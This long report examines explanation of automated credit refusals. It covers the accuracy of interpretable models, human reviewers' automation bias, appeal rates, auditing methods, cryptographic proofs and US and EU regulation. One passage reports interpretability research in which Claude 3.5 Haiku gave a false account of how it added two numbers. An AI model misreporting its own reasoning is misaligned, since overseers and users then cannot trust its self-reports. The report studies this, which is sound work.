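Using an interpretable model probably loses less accuracy than these figures suggest, because Zhao and Cochran's comparison had no additive model. On GiveMeSomeCredit, the additive model closed 0.024 of the 0.026 gap in AUC between the linear model and the best one. If it closed the same proportion here, only about 20 of the 253 extra refusals would remain. That is a rough guess, since refusals may not fall in proportion to the gain in AUC. The XGBoost model also used as many inputs as it could, and Zhao and Cochran found that removing even the weakest ones generally made its predictions worse. An additive model with hundreds of curves might match it but be unreadable.

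The study's funding and data call for caution in the other direction. Two lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, funded it. The data cover only people who obtained credit from someone, so it is unknown how either model would perform on people whom every lender refused.

### Images, free text and language models

The benchmarks on tabular data can't establish how much accuracy interpretable models lose on other kinds of data. Erickson and colleagues excluded images and similar material unless methods for tabular data were a reasonable choice.

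*Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-wrote, describes neural networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples, and reports that they were as accurate as unconstrained networks. A doctor could see which earlier scan the network had matched to a patient's, but couldn't follow how another part of the network determines what counts as similar. This makes the result easier to question than a diagnosis alone, but the network is still less interpretable than a scorecard.

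Free text is even harder for interpretable models. Such a model could give points for each word, but "she has never missed a payment" and "she has missed a payment" contain almost the same words. Language models can distinguish the two because they use word order and context. When a decision depends on the meaning of a long letter, relying on word counts is likely to lose a lot of accuracy.

However, not every decision made by a language model belongs in this group. If a lender gives the model Ana's income, debts and payment history, those facts fit in a table, so the lender can test an additive model on them directly. An employer that uses the same language model to judge how well applicants write has no such alternative to test.

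### Opaque preparation, readable decision

Some researchers use an opaque model to help build a readable one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pre-trained model for tabular data to find which inputs matter in combination, then adds those combinations to an additive model. This narrowed the accuracy gap. Only the additive model is used for the final decision, so the lender can still read exact reasons from it. However, the method can select combinations of three or more inputs, which cannot be shown on a simple graph.

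*XNNTab* (2025) uses an opaque neural network to turn the inputs into new features, then makes those features interpretable before using them to predict. On the hardest of seven datasets, *XNNTab* scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for XGBoost and 0.22 for logistic regression. XGBoost scored higher than *XNNTab* on six of the seven datasets.

This arrangement recovers much of the lost accuracy but moves the problem of faithfulness to the labels on the network's outputs. If the model deducts points for "unstable finances", an employee can check the deduction, but someone still has to show that the label accurately describes what the network computed. Leonelli's proposal to have a language model extract facts from a benefit claim is easier to defend, because the claimant can check a fact such as "employed since March" against her own documents.

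### Who bears the loss

A lender that uses a less accurate model loses more money on defaults and on good customers it turns away. People it wrongly refuses go without the loan, and those who borrow and default face debt collection and a damaged credit record. In Zhao and Cochran's data, the AUC gain from XGBoost was 0.025 for Black and Hispanic consumers and 0.015 for white consumers, and was also larger for people on lower incomes. A rule that forced lenders back to plain logistic regression could therefore do the most harm to groups that fair lending law is meant to protect.

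When a lender keeps an opaque model, it takes part of the benefit as profit, and the harm falls on people refused because of errors that nobody finds. Ana is one of them. XGBoost's better average performance does not help her, because the other Moreau's missed payment would count against her in any model. No published figure shows how many of the 2,879 are in her position, so their number cannot be compared with the 253 people whom the opaque model helps.

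A lender can directly test most of what is disputed about accuracy in its own case. Before seeing any results, the lender and its regulator would agree on how many terms a readable model may have. The lender would then build several kinds of interpretable model and its best opaque one from the same data, and test them on later applicants. It would count mistaken refusals and defaults at the cut-off it uses in practice, separately for each group of applicants. It would also retrain each model several times, because small differences can be due to chance. On the German data, scores varied by about 0.02 from one test to the next, four times the gap between the additive model and the best boosted trees. A lender with a similar result could not justify keeping the opaque model on grounds of accuracy.

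## Whether human reviewers find and correct wrong decisions

Whichever model the lender uses, someone there has to remove the other Moreau's missed payment from Ana's file. Human review can be the main safeguard only if people like her reach a reviewer and the reviewer notices the mistake. But critics think that most people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and that reviewers tend to go along with the software.

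### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The policies assumed that people can do this effectively, but Green concluded from the research then available that they generally can't. People failed to notice bad advice, and when they overrode an algorithm they often made the decision worse. Explanations tended to increase their trust in the algorithm's advice, whether or not it was right.

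Green also objected that having an overseer lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and blame the employee who signed the decision. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Frequent overrides don't show that a reviewer is providing good oversight. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 decisions right and a reviewer reverses one in five at random. On average, she corrects 2 of the 10 wrong decisions and overturns 18 of the 90 right ones. To do more good than harm, she has to reverse a much larger share of the wrong decisions than of the right ones.

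### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals can make that distinction. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

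Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with advice which kind they had. The screen also used LIME to show how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a banker could see that a woman had lost marks for being a woman.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. They slightly favoured women when they had no advice, but the discriminatory AI led them to favour men and also to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI removed the gap between men and women but did not reduce bias based on nationality.

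Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AI's influence was weak, but it was enough to change who got the job or the loan because it pushed in the same direction each time.

Many of them may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever kind they were given. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's point of view, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. A better explanation would do little to change the decisions of a reviewer who already sees the problem and thinks her employer wants her to ignore it.

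### When the reviewer gets an explanation

An explanation might still help a reviewer who wants to find mistakes. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged ten loan applications using 11 facts about each applicant. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. The AI was right about 70% of the time.

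One group saw only the verdict. A second could also consult a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, a what-if tool and two other kinds of explanation. The remaining groups got the same material through a chatbot that either followed a script, steered the conversation towards the factors the participant had relied on, or used GPT-4 to answer questions freely.

The first two rows of the table cover only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI.

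| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot using the participant's factors | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions overall | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI when it was right, though only the scripted chatbot's effect was statistically clear. They also made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer. These effects roughly cancelled out, and no group did significantly better overall than the group with no explanation. The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the group that saw only the AI's verdict, and understood least well which facts affected the AI's decisions.

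The second row matters most for Ana, because a reviewer who is inclined to approve her may change their mind after reading a fluent explanation of why the model refused her. The what-if tool did not prevent this. Ana would know what to ask the tool, but a reviewer has no particular reason to suspect the missed payment.

Other experiments had less consistent results. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several in which written explanations supporting an AI's answer led people to rely on it too much, because they believed plausible explanations without checking them closely. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations made no significant difference to how well people judged when to rely on the AI, but showing the AI's confidence level did help. A confidence score would be less useful in Ana's case, since a model can report high confidence even when the file contains someone else's missed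 payment.

### Professionals at work

The participants in He and colleagues' experiment did not work in lending, and no real loans depended on their answers, which may explain part of their deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts a task unlike their own work. The other four all gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs.

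A large field experiment in college admissions also found little deference to models' scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants to a selective US university from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant.

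Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. A modest effect is still possible, because the margin of error extends to about 1.1 points and only about 4% of these applicants got in. The experiment also can't show whether the officers chose well, because there is no agreed standard for whom a college should admit.

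Criminal courts offer a partial test of whether human reviewers find and correct wrong decisions, since researchers can see whether released defendants failed to appear or were arrested again. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes the first randomised trial, in which a court received a risk score in some cases and not in others. Decisions matched the score's recommendation 70% of the time, but having the score did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the researchers' own analysis of the trial, found that the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the judge. *Man and machine* found no sign in the wider evidence that judges rely too heavily on such scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time.

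Overriding an algorithm can help or harm the person concerned. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child welfare hotline in which workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Human review depends on this kind of selective override. They also describe a bail reform in Kentucky where judges widened the racial gap by departing from a recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

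The most encouraging trial was in child protection in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being taken into care.

Children in families for which the score was available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The score was based on past records, but the workers also knew about the current allegation and any recent change at home, and their notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to this other information. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases.

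Grimon and Mills point out that the court trial included only one judge, while theirs included about 170 workers. But both trials tested people who used a score while making the original decision. Ana's reviewer would look at her case after the software had refused her, and might feel the need for a reason to disagree. None of these experiments tested that situation directly.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

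Even an excellent reviewer cannot help people who never ask for a review. The best figures on how many people ask come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans receive their public health insurance. These plans require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments, and patients can appeal a refusal.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest full-year figures. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000, and left more than 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered, or about 380,000.

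The figures can't show how many wrong refusals stood. The share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong may be lower than four-fifths, because people with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some original requests may have lacked a required document. The figures do show that insurers' reviewers often change a decision once somebody challenges it, which counts against the idea that reviewers always defer.

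These figures also can't show how many refusals an algorithm made or influenced. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but they report to the government only the number of decisions, refusals, appeals and reversals.

Appeal and success rates vary widely. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, patients appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of the appeals. At Centene, 95.5% of appeals succeeded. In traditional Medicare, a government-run program that requires prior approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of first-level appeals. A high success rate could mean fair reviewers or careless first decisions, and a low one could mean sound first decisions or reviewers who approve whatever they are given.

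### Why 460 of 500 mistakes could survive

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people in a year. One in ten appeals, and four in five of those appeals succeed. The lender could truthfully announce that it reverses 80% of the wrong refusals that people appeal. But only 50 people appealed and 40 won, so 460 wrong refusals stand. The share of mistakes corrected is

share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed = 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

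Perfect reviewers would correct only 10 more mistakes. If twice as many people appealed and the reviewers stayed the same, the lender would correct 80 in total. An explanation that makes people less inclined to appeal, as in the Dublin experiment on court rulings, could therefore do more harm than a mediocre reviewer. If the appeal rate fell from 10% to 7%, even perfect reviewers would correct only 35 mistakes, fewer than the imperfect reviewers corrected at 10%.

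The lender knows how many people appealed and how many won, but it doesn't know about the 500 wrong refusals that nobody appealed. To estimate that number, it would have to check a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed. Without such a check, a published reversal rate reveals little about how many wrong refusals go uncorrected.

Medicare patients may also be better placed to appeal than borrowers, because a doctor has already said that they need the treatment. Ana has no professional to support her, and she may find it easier to apply to another lender than to appeal, but the same missed payment would count against her there.

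### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, employees manually checked the applications that a model scored as most likely to be incorrect. The model, which the tax authority used from 2013, learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues list the affair among the scandals that discriminatory decision systems have caused.

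Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that this employee received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The authority stopped payments to thousands of families and demanded large repayments, sometimes over a missing signature or a small contribution that a parent had not paid. The model was only part of the affair, since investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

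The employees did not know why a file had been flagged, so they could not judge whether the reason was a good one. Some might have objected if they had known that nationality had raised the score. A reviewer who decides a case from scratch can manage without the model's reasons, but these employees were looking for faults in files already marked as suspect. That made a fair review harder, because many honest families' paperwork contains some small fault.

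Reviewers also had little room to respond in proportion to what they found. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had not paid the full personal contribution could lose the entire benefit. Parents who went to court often failed too, because the highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. Independent appeals therefore often upheld harmful decisions, since a reviewer can correct a departure from the rules more easily than the rules themselves.

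### What makes a review more likely to work

The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers relevant information that the model did not have. The child protection teams had the current allegation, and the admissions officers had recommendation letters. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those judges seemed to use extra facts well. For example, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little. More information therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell what matters, and the document that ended Ana's old tenancy plainly matters.

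Reviewers should also form their own view of the file before they see the model's result. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises, found that this reduces excessive reliance on AI, although people prefer systems that don't require it. Deciding first isn't enough by itself, since everyone in He and colleagues' experiment did so and many then gave up correct answers. A lender could go further and withhold the score and its explanation until the reviewer has recorded a final decision. If her decision differed from the model's, a second person could compare the two.

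Giving reviewers more time may help less than expected. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and the GPT-4 group took the longest but was also the most likely to give up a correct answer. Reviewers do need some minimum amount of time, since nobody can check a tenancy document in ten seconds, but beyond that, how they use the time matters more than how much they have.

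The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A lender that lets reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but requires a page of reasons for an approval is likely to get fewer approvals. It should require the same amount of writing for either decision.

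The evidence for independence is less direct, because none of these experiments varied whom the reviewer worked for. The bankers who put their employer first give some reason to think it would help. A reviewer whose bonus depends on low default rates has a clear incentive to refuse loans, so Ana would be better protected if the reviewer's pay and promotion did not depend on the outcome of her reviews. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends setting clear rules on when to override an AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

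That data is hard to get for refusals, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar problem for the law, because judging whether an AI has biased a reviewer requires knowing the right decision. A lender can partly avoid the problem by adding test files to reviewers' normal work. Some would contain a planted mistake, such as another person's debt, and others would be sound refusals. The lender would then know how often each reviewer catches the mistakes and how often she reverses sound refusals.

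Finally, a lender can review refusals without waiting for an appeal. Suppose the 500 wrong refusals are among 10,000, and reviewers check all 10,000. Even if they catch only 30% of the mistakes, they correct 150, almost four times as many as the appeals did. But at an hour per file, this would occupy about six full-time employees for a year. If the reviewers also wrongly reversed 2% of the 9,500 correct refusals, the lender would make 190 loans that it should have refused, more than the 150 mistakes it corrected.

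The lender could save money by reviewing only some of the refusals, either those of applicants just below the threshold or those of applicants on whom equally good models disagree. Neither method would necessarily pick out Ana, because a wrongly recorded missed payment could put her well below the threshold in every model. The lender could find her with a simpler check, comparing the address and date on each missed payment with the applicant's address history. It could then send any mismatch to a person before the refusal goes out.

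## Whether regulators, courts and auditors can check explanations

Ana cannot test the reasons in her letter, but she may not need to if someone with access to the model has tested them for her. Such testing would help whichever of the three answers one prefers. People who accept explanations that serve their purpose would no longer have to rely on the lender's word that a useful statement is also true. Those who want to exclude opaque models would have a weaker case, since somebody could confirm at least some explanations of such models. A reviewer who read why the model had refused Ana would be less likely to trust a false account.

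### Changing the factors named in a notice

An auditor who can run the lender's model can test a notice. She takes the refused applicant's file, replaces the values of the factors listed in the notice with those of an applicant the lender would approve, and runs the model again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the decision depended on at least some of those factors.

Suppose she draws 300 notices at random from a year's refusals and finds that 240 of the decisions flip, or 80%. The margin of error is

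1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.045

so the rate for all the year's notices probably lies between 75.5% and 84.5%. This margin covers only the luck of the draw. The choice of benchmark applicant can matter far more.

Take the earlier scorecard with a pass mark of 100 and an applicant who scores 70, and add a second, much stronger benchmark.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Benchmark just above the pass mark | Strong benchmark |
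|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Card debt | 15 | 24 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 104 | 145 |

As before, a two-reason notice based on the weaker benchmark would name time in the job and missed payments. Replacing both adds 22 points, which brings the score to only 92. The notice is accurate but fails the test, as would a notice naming any other pair. With the strong benchmark, replacing any pair flips the decision, so a notice naming two factors at random would pass.

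An 80% pass rate could therefore come from good notices or from a benchmark that is easy to pass. To tell which, the auditor can repeat the test with the same number of factors, chosen at random from those the notice left out. If only 60 of the 300 decisions flip this time, the notices have identified factors that matter more to the decisions than those they left out. If 225 flip, the notices did little better than a random choice. Shanklin and colleagues' argument for a benchmark near the approval threshold also applies here, because such a benchmark makes the audit harder to pass by luck. The auditor should set the benchmark before she sees any results.

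The 60 notices that failed are worth examining further, but some may be accurate. This is because an applicant with nine serious problems can still be refused after the auditor has fixed four of them.

A notice that passes the test can still be faulty. It might name one decisive factor and three that had no effect, which the auditor can often discover by restoring the applicant's own values one at a time. It might also leave out a principal reason, which the official interpretations of Regulation B forbid. If Ana's letter cited only card debt, the auditor might well reverse the refusal by lowering the debt, without ever testing the missed payment. So the auditor also has to change the unnamed factors, and in pairs, because some penalties remain until two problems are fixed together. If the lender's 300 inputs form 20 factors, there are 190 pairs per notice and 57,000 for the whole sample,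 which is little work for a computer. For a single disputed refusal, she could try all the roughly one million combinations.

She would then know exactly how the model responds when Ana's factors take the benchmark's values, but not which of those responses makes a reason "principal". Measures of faithfulness can contradict one another because that same choice is open. More testing can't settle it, but a regulator could by choosing a definition.

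### Auditing from outside

A consumer organisation that cannot run the model might ask borrowers to send in the lender's explanation letters and compare them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many letters this would take in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They assume that the auditor sees the file, decision and explanation for each applicant in a random sample, but cannot submit altered files.

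They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold for similar people. A letter might amount to "we refuse applicants with incomes of €1,800 to €2,000 and card debts above €4,500". The auditor looks for other applicants in that range and counts how often the lender decided differently. The explanation fails if this error rate exceeds a tolerance that she chose beforehand. To estimate the rate, she needs enough people in the range, and the required sample grows roughly in proportion to

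1 / (share of applicants covered by the narrowest explanation)

If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 letters will include about one sent to such an applicant. The organisation would need about 300,000 letters to find 30.

The ranges can shrink very fast as the number of inputs grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which any straight-line explanation for some applicants either is wrong about at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all applicants, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that maximum share is about one person in 1.2 billion. With Ana's 300 inputs, no possible sample would be large enough.

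They designed that example to be difficult, and real credit data may be easier to check. They also accept that auditors can check anchors, the rule-like explanations, on tables with few inputs. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP values don't state a rule for a range of similar people. For the same reason, this auditor would have nothing to compare with the other decisions. An explanation that passed could still mislead, since agreement with decisions about similar people is only a minimum requirement.

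The Austrian expert suggested showing the phone customer at least 25 comparable profiles. Even if these were chosen at random from similar customers and all fitted the explanation, it could still be wrong about as many as one similar customer in nine, at the usual 95% confidence. Profiles picked by the company itself would prove nothing about the explanation's accuracy.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that explanations can be checked only by an auditor with much greater access to the model. Such an auditor could create as many files similar to Ana's as the audit required, instead of waiting for people with similar files to apply for loans.

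### Showing the model to an authority or court

Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed material to the authority or court. This could provide the access that outside auditors lack, but only if the company hands over a working copy of the model, because nobody can test a printout of two thousand decision trees. The authority would also need Ana's file as the model received it, the approval threshold and the settings of the explanation method.

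It would also need people who could use them. In *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that financial authorities will have to train their staff to understand what firms submit about explainability, and that even interpretable models can be hard to understand. A court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did, but the fee would soon exceed the value of a phone contract at €10 a month. Testing a few hundred notices together spreads the cost and can reveal faults that harmed people who never complained.

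Confidentiality also weakens the check. If Ana can't see what the expert saw, she can't object that the expert tested the wrong thing. An authority could partly make up for this by publishing its test method and running what-if questions she submits.

It would still have to establish that the model it received is the one used to refuse her. A dishonest lender could make decisions with one model and give inspectors a different one.

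### Proving that the lender ran the stated method

Cryptography can prevent that kind of switch without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for LIME.

Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the lender cannot later produce different parameters that match it. The lender can commit to LIME's settings in the same way. When Ana applies, she and the lender each supply a random number. These two numbers determine the altered copies of her file that LIME uses, so the lender can't keep drawing new copies until the explanation looks harmless. The lender then sends her the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without disclosing the secret numbers in the calculation, that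 the lender did it correctly. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets with 14 to 23 inputs, two of them about credit. Each explanation used 300 altered copies and named five inputs. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a large server, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The system saves computation partly by proving that LIME's formula is close to the best possible fit, which is easier than repeating the fitting. But the models were tiny, with two layers of 16 units in the networks and five or six decision trees in the others, so the computation needed for two thousand trees is unknown.

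A valid proof would show Ana that the committed model refused her and that LIME, run as promised, produced this explanation. She would still not know whether LIME had described the model faithfully. Yadav and colleagues point out that a lender could train a biased model to produce innocuous explanations and then commit to that model. Preventing this would require another proof, about the training, which other researchers have studied. The proof also doesn't check the facts in the file, so the other Moreau's missed payment would go unnoticed.

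The same tools might be more useful for proving a simpler claim, such as a counterfactual. This requires only two runs of the model, one on Ana's file and one on the same file with less debt, and cryptographers can already prove single runs for some models. A lender could then prove that "with €2,000 less card debt, we would have accepted you", which is much clearer than a LIME weight. The lender could still pick the most convenient counterfactual. To prevent this, it could also commit to a rule for choosing one, and outsiders could verify that it had followed the rule.

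### Tracing a decision inside the model

Tracing the decision to refuse Ana through the lender's model requires no new research. But if each tree in the model is six levels deep, the trace could contain 12,000 yes-or-no tests, and nobody could tell from it why she was refused.

Even the individual steps of a large language model are hard to interpret, because they are operations on long lists of unlabelled numbers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe one attempt to interpret them, the attribution graphs that Anthropic's researchers published in March 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a stand-in for the model from features that people could label, such as "Texas", and mapped which features contributed to an answer. They then tested the map by changing features inside the real model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used a Texas feature to answer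 "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

This is much like the test of a refusal notice, except that the changes are made inside the model instead of in the file. It can also show that a model's account of its own reasoning is false. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

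Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model, and a lender in late 2026 would probably use a far more capable one. Methods may also have improved, but a lender has to explain every refusal, so a success rate near one in four would be far too low. Such tracing might be more useful to a regulator that already suspects a particular fault, such as a model inferring applicants' sex from their other data and relying on it.

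### What supervisors ask of banks

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors require more explainability for riskier uses, and several explanation methods together where one is not informative enough. Developers might have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. The paper also proposes exceptions that would let a bank keep a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if the model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and readiness to stop using the model quickly.

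Few lenders could meet that condition with data like GiveMeSomeCredit, where an additive model almost matched the best opaque one. The proposal also concerns a bank's duties to its supervisor, so even with an exception, Ana's lender would still have to explain the refusal to her.

US supervisors ask for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which would include a model like the one that refused Ana. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one practical way to assess a model's design, and doesn't mention adverse action notices. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following the guidance, but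 they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices.

One of the other two agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. At the same time, it rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and a handbook booklet on model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that booklet to show that banks were expected to decide whether a model is explainable enough for its use.

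The OCC (2026) has a newer framework for examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026. Under the framework, banks could apply stricter controls where a failure could have worse consequences, and uses with serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. These considerations are illustrative, and examiners are to use their own judgement. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

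Regulation B would therefore give an agency a firmer basis for the audit of 300 notices than the guidance on model risk, because it makes the accuracy of the notice a legal duty. The guidance mainly protects banks from their own models.

### The unfinished European standards

In the EU, much of the practical detail will come from technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act, but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

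The standard on quality management, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert lists it as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force since 14 October. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the European Commission still reviews whether it can publish the reference, according to its *General FAQ*.

The standards most relevant to checking explanations are less advanced. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists those on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that an international standard on logging had reached its final draft by June. Both logging standards are meant to support Article 12 of the Act, on record-keeping.

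To save time, the European standards bodies decided in 2025 that a delayed AI standard could skip its formal vote if the comment stage went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If the vote is skipped, comments received at that stage must wait for the standard's next version, so an early edition may contain faults that national experts have already pointed out. The Act's requirements for credit scoring and hiring systems do not apply until December 2027, which leaves some time.

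### When the provider holds the evidence

Ana's lender owes her the explanation, but it bought the model from a software company. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an automated decision often comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people at several organisations, and that the organisation that must explain the decision often lacks the evidence. Business software tends to log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often leaves out the model version, the configuration, the thresholds and any later processing that shaped the result.

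Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the financial firms that responded only partially understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Supervisors treat such models differently. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model on the best information available. Under US guidance, it is sound practice for a bank to develop an understanding of the model's design, data and performance, even if the vendor withholds code, data or methodology.

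The Emirati rule gives a lender the strongest reason to demand records before signing a contract. The Japanese approach allows a provider to make the sale without disclosing its secrets.

For an auditor to repeat Ana's refusal months later, someone must have kept

- her 300 facts exactly as the model received them, with the source of each;
- the version of the model and the approval threshold in force that day;
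- the explanation method, its settings, its reference data and any random numbers it used;
- any rule or person that changed the result afterwards.

Her facts would take up a few kilobytes. A model of two thousand trees, each six levels deep, has at most 254,000 branching points and end points, so a copy of each version would take up only a few megabytes. The cost of storage is therefore a poor reason not to keep them. Keeping only the version number is not enough, because an auditor can't run a model that the provider has deleted. The lender's contract with the provider should give the lender either an archived copy of the model or the right to have the provider run tests on one.

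Good records would make most of these checks possible, and they might help Ana even if nobody reran the model. With those records, the missed payment could be traced to the credit bureau and to an address she had already left.

Records are hardest to secure when the lender uses a language model that runs on the provider's computers. The lender can save Ana's file, its instructions to the model and the answer, but it usually can't save the model. Providers update and replace hosted models, so a court that took up her case a year later might find that nobody could run the one the lender had used to refuse her.
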